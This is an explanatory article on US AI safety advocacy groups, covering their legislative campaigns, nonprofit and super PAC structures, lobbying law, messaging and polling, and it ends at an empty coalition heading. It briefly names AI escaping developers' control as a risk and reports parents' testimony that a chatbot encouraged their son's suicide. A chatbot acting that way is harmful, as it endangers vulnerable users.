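# AI safety policy advocacy: the organizations and their legislative campaigns

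## Who the advocates are and what they want

AI safety policy advocates try to persuade governments to pass laws that reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Those risks include AI helping people build biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems escaping their developers' control. Most of the organizations that do this work full time are small American nonprofits founded in 2023 or later. They have backed laws in California, New York and Illinois and resisted attempts in Congress to override such laws, against opponents with much larger lobbying budgets.

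A safety advocacy organization asks legislators to vote for or against particular bills and has no AI product to sell. Research institutes usually analyze bills rather than lobby on them. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares state bills on advanced AI with the European Union's AI Act. Evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test AI models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Company lobbyists do much the same daily work as advocacy groups and may even want the same law, but they represent a business that the law would regulate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbying covered AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity.

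In practice, these organizations' roles overlap. The lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a September 2026 letter to the Senate demanding binding federal rules, and FAR.AI, a research organization, signed it. The Future of Life Institute, which also signed, both lobbies and gives grants.

### How the field formed

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was mostly researchers who worried about catastrophic AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on the subject since the mid-2000s and the Future of Life Institute since 2014, but legislators paid little attention. ChatGPT brought the subject to a wider audience. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking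 governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, although more than 33,000 people signed the letter, by the count of Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the call for a pause, but they signed this statement, probably because it proposed no policy.

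Neither letter included a bill, and new organizations took up the legislative work. CAIS set up a lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, in 2023. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for AI Policy followed late that year, though the Center for AI Policy has since stopped most of its work for lack of money. Sneha Revanur had already founded Encode in 2020, at the age of 15, as a network of unpaid students. She told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in 2026 that volunteer energy had proved hard to turn into results, and that Encode had moved to uniting groups that already had a stake in AI policy, from conservative family organizations to Hollywood actors.

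### The main US groups

The CAIS Action Fund had only four employees in 2024, the year it co-sponsored California's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047, according to a copy of its tax filing on the data site Siviq. It paid outside lobbyists and lawyers about $978,000, well over one and a half times what it spent on staff. The fund's *Action Fund Team* lists its executive director, Varun Krovi, as a former congressional chief of staff. The fund describes its purpose in national security terms, as keeping US leadership in AI while guarding against threats from the technology.

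Encode now has ten named staff. On its website, it claims a part in all three state laws on advanced AI, as a sponsor of California's SB 53 and a supporter of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes a bill and campaigns for it, while the legislator who introduces it is called the author. SB 53 had other sponsors, including the Secure AI Project. People also move between the groups. For example, Nathan Calvin, one of the CAIS Action Fund's four employees in 2024, is now Encode's general counsel.

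Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works mainly in Washington and has the broadest remit of the newer groups. It lists current harms, national security and emerging risks as its concerns. Its founders are Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, and Eric Gastfriend, who ran a digital health company. They promised at the start, in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, to take money from individuals and not from industry. In September 2026 ARI opened a branch to lobby in all 50 states (Route Fifty, *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, 2026).

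The Secure AI Project keeps a lower profile. Nick Beckstead, who spent seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, leads it, and it does not publish its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Alliance for Secure AI focuses more on the public than on legislators. It launched in June 2025 with an advertising campaign that had different messages for different political audiences, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. The Future of Life Institute is by far the richest of the six, and Encode lists it as a funder.

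The groups are hard to compare by size because they disclose different information. The table draws on tax data in Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*, a quarterly report that Encode filed with the U.S. Senate (2025), and totals from Legis1, a vendor of legislative data. It fills gaps with two Congress.wiki summaries of lobbying filings, *Encode AI Corporation* and *Future of Life Institute*. A 501(c)(3) is a charity that may lobby only within limits, while a 501(c)(4) is a social welfare nonprofit with no such limits.

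| Group | Founded | Legal form | Size or spending | Best-known work | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | $2.39 million spent in 2024, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists | Co-sponsor of SB 1047 | Siviq |
| Encode | 2020 | 501(c)(4) | $50,000 on federal lobbying, April to June 2025 | Sponsor of SB 53; coalition defending state AI laws | U.S. Senate, Congress.wiki |
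| ARI | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | $5.2 million revenue in 2024; $2.81 million on lobbying from April 2024 to early 2026 | Lobbying Congress | Lucido Data, Legis1 |
| Secure AI Project | By 2025 | Nonprofit | Donors undisclosed | Co-sponsor of SB 53 | Washington Examiner |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 501(c)(3) | $21.3 million revenue in 2024; about $450,000 on federal lobbying through March 2026 | The 2023 pause letter | Longterm Wiki, Congress.wiki |
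| Alliance for Secure AI | 2025 | 501(c)(3) | Six-figure advertising campaign in June 2025 | Public education | Wikipedia |

Federal reports leave out state lobbying, so the figure for Encode understates the spending of a group whose main victories came in state capitals. Even with generous allowance for that, the companies spend far more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than two and a half times what ARI spent in about two years. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic supports some regulation, and the safety side has substantial money for elections. Public First Action, an allied nonprofit, put its fundraising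 at $80 million in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

### The range of demands

Nearly all the laws these groups want apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which the law applies. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

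Engineers estimate the number of operations used in training with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold.

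A developer can calculate how much computation a model will need before training begins, and a university laboratory can be confident of staying below the threshold. But as training methods improve, later models can match earlier ones with far less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger. Some laws therefore add a second test. SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS warns that disagreements over definitions and scope look small but have often stalled legislation.

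The mildest demand is transparency. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, which is a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, and report serious incidents to the state. Advocates usually also ask for whistleblower protections, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company follows its plan. All six groups in the table support at least the transparency requirements, which are the core of the California and New York laws.

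The next step is to require an audit by someone independent of the developer, as Illinois did in SB 315. A further step is for the government to write and enforce safety standards. In the September 2026 letter to the Senate, all six groups asked for both. They also asked Congress to set a floor that states could exceed and to avoid preempting, or overriding, state laws. They called these measures "the minimum threshold that we would expect" from a federal law, so the letter is better evidence of what the groups agree on than of how far each would go.

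Licensing is a stricter demand, which the letter did not include. Under a licensing system, a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases a powerful model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug. The Center for AI Policy drafted a federal bill proposing a similar system.

The groups at the far end of the range want development to stop. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems. ControlAI, which started in Britain, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically every mental task. MIRI wants governments to agree on a halt and verify it. These groups would use a compute threshold to cap what anyone may build, whereas SB 53 uses one to decide who must file documents. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned at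 both ends of the range. It signed the letter to the Senate, and in October 2025 it published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

The two ends disagree mostly about how much time there is to act. In the interview with Qureshi, Revanur conceded that many companies were already writing safety plans before any law required them. The argument for such laws is that they prepare states to act quickly if Congress does not, and that each law makes the next one easier. California passed no audit requirement, for example, but Illinois then did. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can accept all of this and still think the process is too slow. The two positions are sometimes compatible in practice. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed the Senate letter as an individual, though neither PauseAI nor ControlAI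 is among the signatories.

### The opposing side

The opponents of these laws are also a coalition. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) summarizes the investors' case as a claim that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches big incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' rules. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress take the companies' objections to state capitals, where they argue that a patchwork of laws would burden small firms most. Free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute object on principle, arguing that the law should punish harmful uses of a technology and leave its development alone, that forecasts of catastrophe are too speculative to justify present burdens, and that delayed medicines and services do real harm even though nobody can identify the victims. The companies do not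 agree on everything. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* accepts incident reporting and independent audits as essential elements of a national standard and warns against "policy creep" beyond them. OpenAI and the signatories of the Senate letter are therefore fairly close on audits, but they disagree about whether states may go further.

### How a bill becomes law

A state legislator introduces a bill, and the leadership sends it to one or more committees. Each committee can amend the bill and hold a hearing where supporters and opponents testify. Many bills fail at this stage, often because the chair never calls a vote. A bill that costs the state money usually also has to pass a fiscal committee, which in California can block it without public debate. If the bill gets through committee, the full chamber votes on it, and in every state but Nebraska the process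 repeats in a second chamber. Both chambers must approve the same wording.

The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house but has not done so for decades, so a campaign there needs the governor's consent as well as the votes. New York's governor can also bargain over a bill that both houses have passed and sign it on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterward.

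Congress follows the same outline, and its committees amend bills in sessions called markups. The Senate is the harder chamber, since most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority, but their provisions must have a real effect on the budget. The president can sign or veto a bill, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto.

Few bills on a single subject reach a floor vote in Congress, so both sides try to attach their provisions to large packages that leaders are determined to pass. Encode, for example, reported to the U.S. Senate that its two lobbyists worked on two such packages in the spring of 2025. They lobbied on provisions of the annual defense bill concerning an AI reliability program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and on the preemption of state AI laws in that year's reconciliation package, the One Big Beautiful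 Bill Act.

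## Choosing a legal form and funding lobbying

The legal form of a US group that wants to lobby determines how much it may lobby, whether it may take part in elections, and who is likely to fund it. Most groups choose between two kinds of nonprofit, the 501(c)(3) charity and the 501(c)(4) social welfare group, both named after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax. Groups that want to influence elections sometimes add a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

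| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Election work | None for or against candidates | Some, if it is not the primary activity | Unlimited, but independent of candidates |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Public naming of donors | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |

Gifts to charities are tax-deductible, but charities may do only limited lobbying. They also may not take part in election campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Under IRS guidance, a 501(c)(4) may make lobbying its main activity, but its donors cannot deduct gifts that pay for lobbying or politics, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Rules Governing Nonprofits and Political Activity* (2013).

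Super PACs may take unlimited money from individuals, corporations and unions under the Federal Election Commission's advisory opinion *AO 2010-11* (2010). They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money can stay hidden if the donor is a 501(c)(4) that keeps its own donors private.

The limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work is unclear. Its primary purpose must be social welfare, but the rule gives no percentage, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* describes disputes even over how to measure campaign activity. Many lawyers advise keeping election work below half of all spending. The IRS sometimes enforces the rule. In *Determination Letter 202402015* (2024), it refused 501(c)(4) status to a group whose main activity was politics.

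### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may be no more than an "insubstantial" part of a charity's work, which is a hard standard to plan around. A charity can instead choose the spending test in section 501(h) of the tax code by filing a short form, Form 5768, at any time in the tax year. The choice stands until the charity revokes it. The test counts only spending, so unpaid volunteers' work doesn't count toward the limit.

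The allowance is a percentage of what the charity spends on its exempt purposes, and the percentage falls as spending rises. With the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $2 million a year may spend $250,000 on lobbying:

| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
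| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the allowance, here $62,500, on grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). The total allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year ($225,000 on the first $1.5 million, plus 5 percent of the other $15.5 million). The test therefore allows small charities to spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. A charity that spends $2 million can use 12.5 percent of its budget for lobbying, while one that spends $50 million can use only 2 percent.

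A charity that exceeds its limit in any year owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess. If the charity in the example spent $100,000 on grassroots lobbying, it would owe $9,375, even if its total lobbying was well under $250,000. A charity can lose its exemption for repeated overspending, but only if its lobbying over four years exceeds its combined allowance by more than half. In a regulation's worked example, reproduced by FindLaw, a charity spent $420,000 against a combined allowance of $355,000. It would owe $16,250 in tax for the three years in which it overspent but keep its exemption, because its spending was below the $532,500 threshold.

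### What counts as lobbying

Much of an advocacy group's daily work does not count as lobbying under the tax rules. The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines direct lobbying as a communication that refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it, and is addressed to a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps write legislation. Grassroots lobbying meets the same two conditions on content but addresses the public and adds a call to action, which can be a request to contact a legislator, a legislator's phone number, a ready-made petition, or just the name of an undecided committee member.

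A charity's newsletter could praise a bill on AI audits without lobbying, as long as it did not urge readers to act. But if a charity buys a mass-media advertisement in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill, the IRS may presume that the ad is grassroots lobbying even without a call to action. For ballot measures, the voters count as the legislature, so asking them to vote yes is direct lobbying, which has a larger limit than grassroots lobbying.

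Discussing broad problems does not count as lobbying. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk named no bill, so it would not count. Asking an agency to write a regulation a certain way is not lobbying either, as the IRS (2004) confirmed in a letter to a charity. Once an AI safety law has passed, a charity can therefore spend as much as it likes on telling the responsible agency how to carry it out.

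The most useful exception for research organizations covers nonpartisan analysis. The analysis may support or oppose a bill, provided that it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The charity must also make it available to more than one side of the debate. In one of the regulation's examples, a study of a pesticide concludes that the Senate should pass a pending ban and names the undecided senators on the committee. The study does not count as lobbying, but it would if it ended by telling readers to write to those senators.

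A charity can give technical advice to a legislative committee without lobbying if the committee asks for it in writing. The request must come from the legislative body or a committee, so a written request from one legislator's aide does not qualify. If the charity offers testimony on a bill on its own initiative, that is direct lobbying. A charity that expects to give frequent testimony should get the committee chair's written request first and keep it.

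### How foundation money reaches groups that lobby

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face stricter lobbying rules than other charities. They must pay a penalty tax on anything they spend on lobbying, including grants earmarked for it, meaning the recipient has agreed, in writing or orally, to use the money to lobby. A foundation that fails to correct the violation owes a further tax equal to the amount spent, and its managers may personally owe up to $20,000, according to Robinson Bradshaw's *Understanding the Limits on Lobbying by Grantmakers*.

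Foundations can still fund charities that lobby, in two ways. The simpler is a general support grant, which the charity may use as it sees fit. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that if the foundation has not earmarked the money, it owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying.

The other way is for a foundation to fund a specific project that includes some lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* sets two conditions: the foundation must not earmark the money for lobbying, and its grants to the project that year must not exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a $200,000 project with $20,000 budgeted for lobbying. A foundation could give up to $180,000 without owing tax on the grant, but if it gave the full $200,000, it would owe tax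 on $20,000.

The foundation does not have to ask who else is funding the project. Two foundations could each give $100,000 to that project and cover its entire cost, lobbying included, and neither would owe tax. The foundation may also rely on a budget signed by an officer of the charity, unless it has reason to doubt the figures. In another of the regulation's examples, a charity budgets half of a $100,000 project for lobbying but spends $90,000 on it. A foundation that had already paid $40,000 owes nothing for that year. If it pays another $40,000 the next year and the same thing happens, it owes tax on $30,000, because the first year's spending gave it reason to doubt the budget.

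Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) reports that many foundations forbid any use of their project grants for lobbying. The IRS does not require this restriction in grants to public charities, so a charity that plans to lobby has good reason to ask the foundation to remove it or to give general support instead.

A foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) must investigate the group beforehand, sign an agreement with specific terms, collect a written report and tell the IRS about the grant. Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017) notes that many foundations avoid such grants because of the paperwork. The 501(c)(4) may spend the money on research or public education but not on lobbying, so it has to pay its lobbyists from other sources.

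A 501(c)(4)'s lobbying money usually comes from individuals, who can give without a penalty tax but get no deduction. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, a $100,000 gift to a charity costs $65,000 after tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000. Companies can give too, though a group that takes money from AI developers has to explain why.

### Pairing a charity with a lobbying group

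Many advocates set up both kinds of nonprofit, so that the charity can raise deductible gifts and foundation grants for research and education while the 501(c)(4) lobbies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the CAIS Action Fund are one example. The charity received about $9.2 million from one foundation, Good Ventures, in 2023, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The Action Fund took in $718,870 from all sources that year, according to Cause IQ, though it was new and had only two employees, according to Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*.

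In 2024, the Action Fund spent $501,237 on outside lobbyists alone. A charity with the same $2.39 million budget could legally have spent only about $269,500 on all its lobbying. To be allowed $501,237, a charity would need to spend about $7 million a year overall.

The two organizations in a pair must be separate legal entities, each with its own board, bank account and books, although the boards can overlap. They can share staff and an office if each pays its share, and they usually document how staff divide their time with timesheets. For example, if a charity's policy analyst costs $150,000 a year in salary and benefits and spends 30 percent of their time on the 501(c)(4)'s work, the 501(c)(4) should pay the charity $45,000, plus a fair part of the rent and other overhead.

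The most serious mistake is to let the charity subsidize its 501(c)(4) partner. If the partner does not pay for the analyst's time, the charity may have to count the $45,000 against its own lobbying limit. If the analyst was helping a candidate, the charity has broken the ban on election work and could lose its exemption. A charity that has lost its exemption for excessive lobbying may not then become a 501(c)(4).

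If a charity publishes a report that takes a view on a bill, and its partner then mails the report to the public with a request to call Congress, the cost of producing the report can count as grassroots lobbying by the charity. Only costs paid in the six months before the report is first used with a call to action can count. The charity can protect itself by first distributing the report widely for purposes other than lobbying, for example to universities and newspapers. The IRS scrutinizes a related organization's use of the report more closely than an unrelated one's.

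A 501(c)(4) can also have super PACs. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety laws, has ties to three super PACs. Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Public First PAC is bipartisan. Separate committees let the network support both parties without asking donors to fund both. Groups can also overlap in leadership. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, co-founded Public First Action.

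In the spring of 2026, Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), had more than $50 million in cash, while the three super PACs together had under $3 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million. Holding the money in a 501(c)(4) keeps other donors private and lets the network choose later between lobbying, public education and elections. But transfers to the super PACs count as election work, so Public First Action cannot make them its primary activity.

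A 501(c)(4) may also pay to set up and run a super PAC and raise money for it. Wiley Rein's *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs* (2010) explains that the FEC allowed the Club for Growth, a conservative 501(c)(4), to do so that year. A 501(c)(4) and its super PAC can plan together, since the ban on coordination concerns candidates and parties. If a super PAC coordinates an advertisement with a candidate, the cost counts as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. An FEC brochure describes a three-part test for coordination, based on who pays, what the message contains and how the two sides dealt with each other.

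Restrictions on coordinating with candidates are awkward for a group that lobbies legislators while its super PAC tries to influence their elections. Its lobbyists can discuss a bill with a member of Congress, but they should avoid discussing the member's campaign strategy. The FEC has become more permissive in some areas and now lets super PACs coordinate paid door-to-door canvassing with candidates, a decision that the Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticizes.

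### Federal lobbying reports

Groups that lobby the federal government must also comply with the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which has its own definition of lobbying. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organization must register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter and employs at least one lobbyist. A lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over any three months. Outside lobbying firms must register separately for each client that pays them more than $3,500 a quarter.

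Each quarter, the organization reports its lobbying expenses, the issues and bill numbers it worked on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and the names of its lobbyists. It rounds expenses to the nearest $10,000, so Encode, which reported $50,000 for the spring of 2025, could have spent anywhere from about $45,000 to $55,000. The total includes fees to outside firms, which file their own reports, so adding the two together counts those fees twice. Registered organizations and their lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year.

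The reports do not show which members of Congress a lobbyist met, or whether the group supported or opposed a bill. They also omit state lobbying and most grassroots spending. For example, if a group pays for a plan to influence Congress and then runs advertisements asking people to call their representatives, it reports the cost of the plan but not of the advertising space. Most donors are also missing, because a group has to name a funder only if the funder gives more than $5,000 toward its lobbying in a quarter and also helps direct that lobbying. Even then, the group can sometimes list the funder on its website instead.

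Charities may report under the tax definitions, in which case their totals include state and grassroots lobbying. A charity's total may therefore cover different activities from a 501(c)(4)'s, which makes it hard to compare, for example, the Future of Life Institute with Encode.

Anyone who knowingly fails to comply faces a civil fine of up to $200,000, and up to five years in prison if the violation is corrupt. Enforcement is light. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, the GAO, found that prosecutors took no civil or criminal action against lobbyists under the law in 2025. Based on a sample of 101 reports, the audit estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of filings, but that 22 percent of filings may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' earlier government jobs. The audit did not cover groups that should have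 registered but never did.

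## Choosing a message and building a coalition

Advocates have to describe the dangers of AI to people who may never have thought about them. They can present the same bill as protection against human extinction, as national defense, or as a check on billionaires. Each description attracts different allies, who bring their own ideas about what the law should do.

### Six ways to present the danger

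PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI speak most openly about extinction and loss of control. This message is closest to what worries the field's founders, and it has reached some politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI's offices in February 2026 and now talks about extinction at length. But the message has not drawn large crowds. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March attracted at most a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. (Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety groups.) *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners should lead with nearer harms. It explains that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and don't recognize their own lives in the extinction scenario.

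Milder wording does better. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 US adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Stronger wording can backfire, as it did when CAIS parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

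Arguments about national security appeal to defense-minded legislators, especially Republicans, and the CAIS Action Fund describes its whole purpose in these terms. But talk of foreign threats also risks supporting the industry's argument for developing AI quickly. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after respondents considered the threat of China leading in AI. Half of respondents still preferred limits.

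Child safety appeals to parents in both parties. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son Adam, who they say took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Encode works with bereaved parents, and Humans First, a populist group that CAIS helped to start, also campaigns on the issue. The resulting bills often have little to do with frontier models. Humans First backed a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have companion chatbot accounts, Spitfire News reported. Companies can also use the child safety message. Some child safety groups left one coalition when they realized that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

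Jobs are the natural subject for unions. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier, though only 30 percent of employed people were concerned about their own jobs. The usual remedies for job losses, such as taxing AI companies or compensating workers, would not make AI models safer.

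Corporate accountability appeals to people on the left and right who distrust rich technology executives, but it can antagonize companies whose cooperation an advocate needs. In 2025, OpenAI served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel at his home. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, objected publicly but said that OpenAI wanted to be a force for good. She later told 80,000 Hours that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists on every state bill and needed to be able to work with them.

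Advocates aim religious and family arguments at conservatives, particularly evangelicals. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says the core belief is that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller took a similar approach in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, introducing himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. But people who accept these arguments may not want AI to slow down. Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly." When a commenter on *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* doubted that conservative opposition would survive an AI that promoted conservative values, Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to.

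### What voters say, and how much they care

Polls find wide support for regulating AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. The most quoted result is Gallup's, reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall). The poll's interview dates come from Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. The table compares it with Quinnipiac's poll, Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a June 2026 poll for The Center Square, and the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

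| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, from Vigers and Lall | April 25–May 5, 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Demand Progress | October 2025 | 2,000 adults | More government oversight, even if progress is slower, or faster progress, even with less oversight? | 54% oversight, 23% speed |
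| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| The Center Square | June 1–4, 2026 | 2,585 respondents | Is there too much government regulation of AI, too little or about the right amount? | 45% too little, 13% too much |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

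In Gallup's poll, 80 percent favored caution when the question mentioned rules for safety and data security. Support was 26 points lower in a Demand Progress poll that asked about nearly the same trade-off but mentioned "government oversight" instead. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted, so its result is weak evidence of support for any particular bill. Gallup also found that 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

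The gap between the Quinnipiac and Center Square polls may partly reflect the answers offered, since 23 percent of The Center Square's respondents chose "about the right amount," which Quinnipiac did not offer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 65 percent of respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* said the government had done "too little." In all these polls, far more people want additional regulation than want less.

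Wording made a much larger difference in the polls on SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates stronger AI rules, published a poll in favor of the bill (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). Bold Decision polled 1,005 likely voters for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). AIPI then worked with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation, to write a third poll, of 1,018 likely voters (AIPI, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

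| Poll | Date | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July 2024 | Requires safety tests and creates liability for catastrophic harm; gives arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce, from Rosenblatt | August 9–12, 2024 | Creates a new state agency and could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars; gives only opposing arguments | 28% | 46% |
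| AIPI with Ball | September 13–14, 2024 | Requires safety protocols and audits of large AI models and creates a state board; gives arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Respondents supported the bill by 39 points in AIPI's first poll and opposed it by 18 points in the Chamber's. Just before the Chamber asked about the bill, its respondents read that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. In the question itself, the Chamber warned that startups might have to pay if they did not obey "orders from state bureaucrats." The Chamber told The American Prospect that it took the question from the bill's language on penalties, but the question included no reason to support the bill and did not mention that the bill's requirements were for developers of large models.

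The joint poll is the best of the three because a supporter and a critic of regulation agreed on the wording. It still did not show how the bill would fare in a hard-fought campaign. Respondents favored the supporters by 54 to 28 percent after comparing longer arguments from each side, and by 48 to 33 percent when they also saw which public figures were on each side. By then, the supporters' lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15.

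Answers about who should regulate are just as sensitive to wording. The Chamber's respondents preferred federal to state policymaking by 51 to 25 percent. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

People can support regulation without caring much about it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, but only 21 percent put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI had tripled since December 2025 and was about the same as the shares choosing crime and taxes, but 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

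Brad Carson of Public First overlooked this distinction when he said in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that his side would rather have $50 million and 85 percent of public sentiment than $100 million and 15 percent. A legislator has little to fear from an 85 percent majority if few of those people will vote on the issue. Revanur was more cautious, saying in May 2026 that AI was quickly gaining importance but would not yet motivate many voters in that year's midterms.

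### Assembling a coalition

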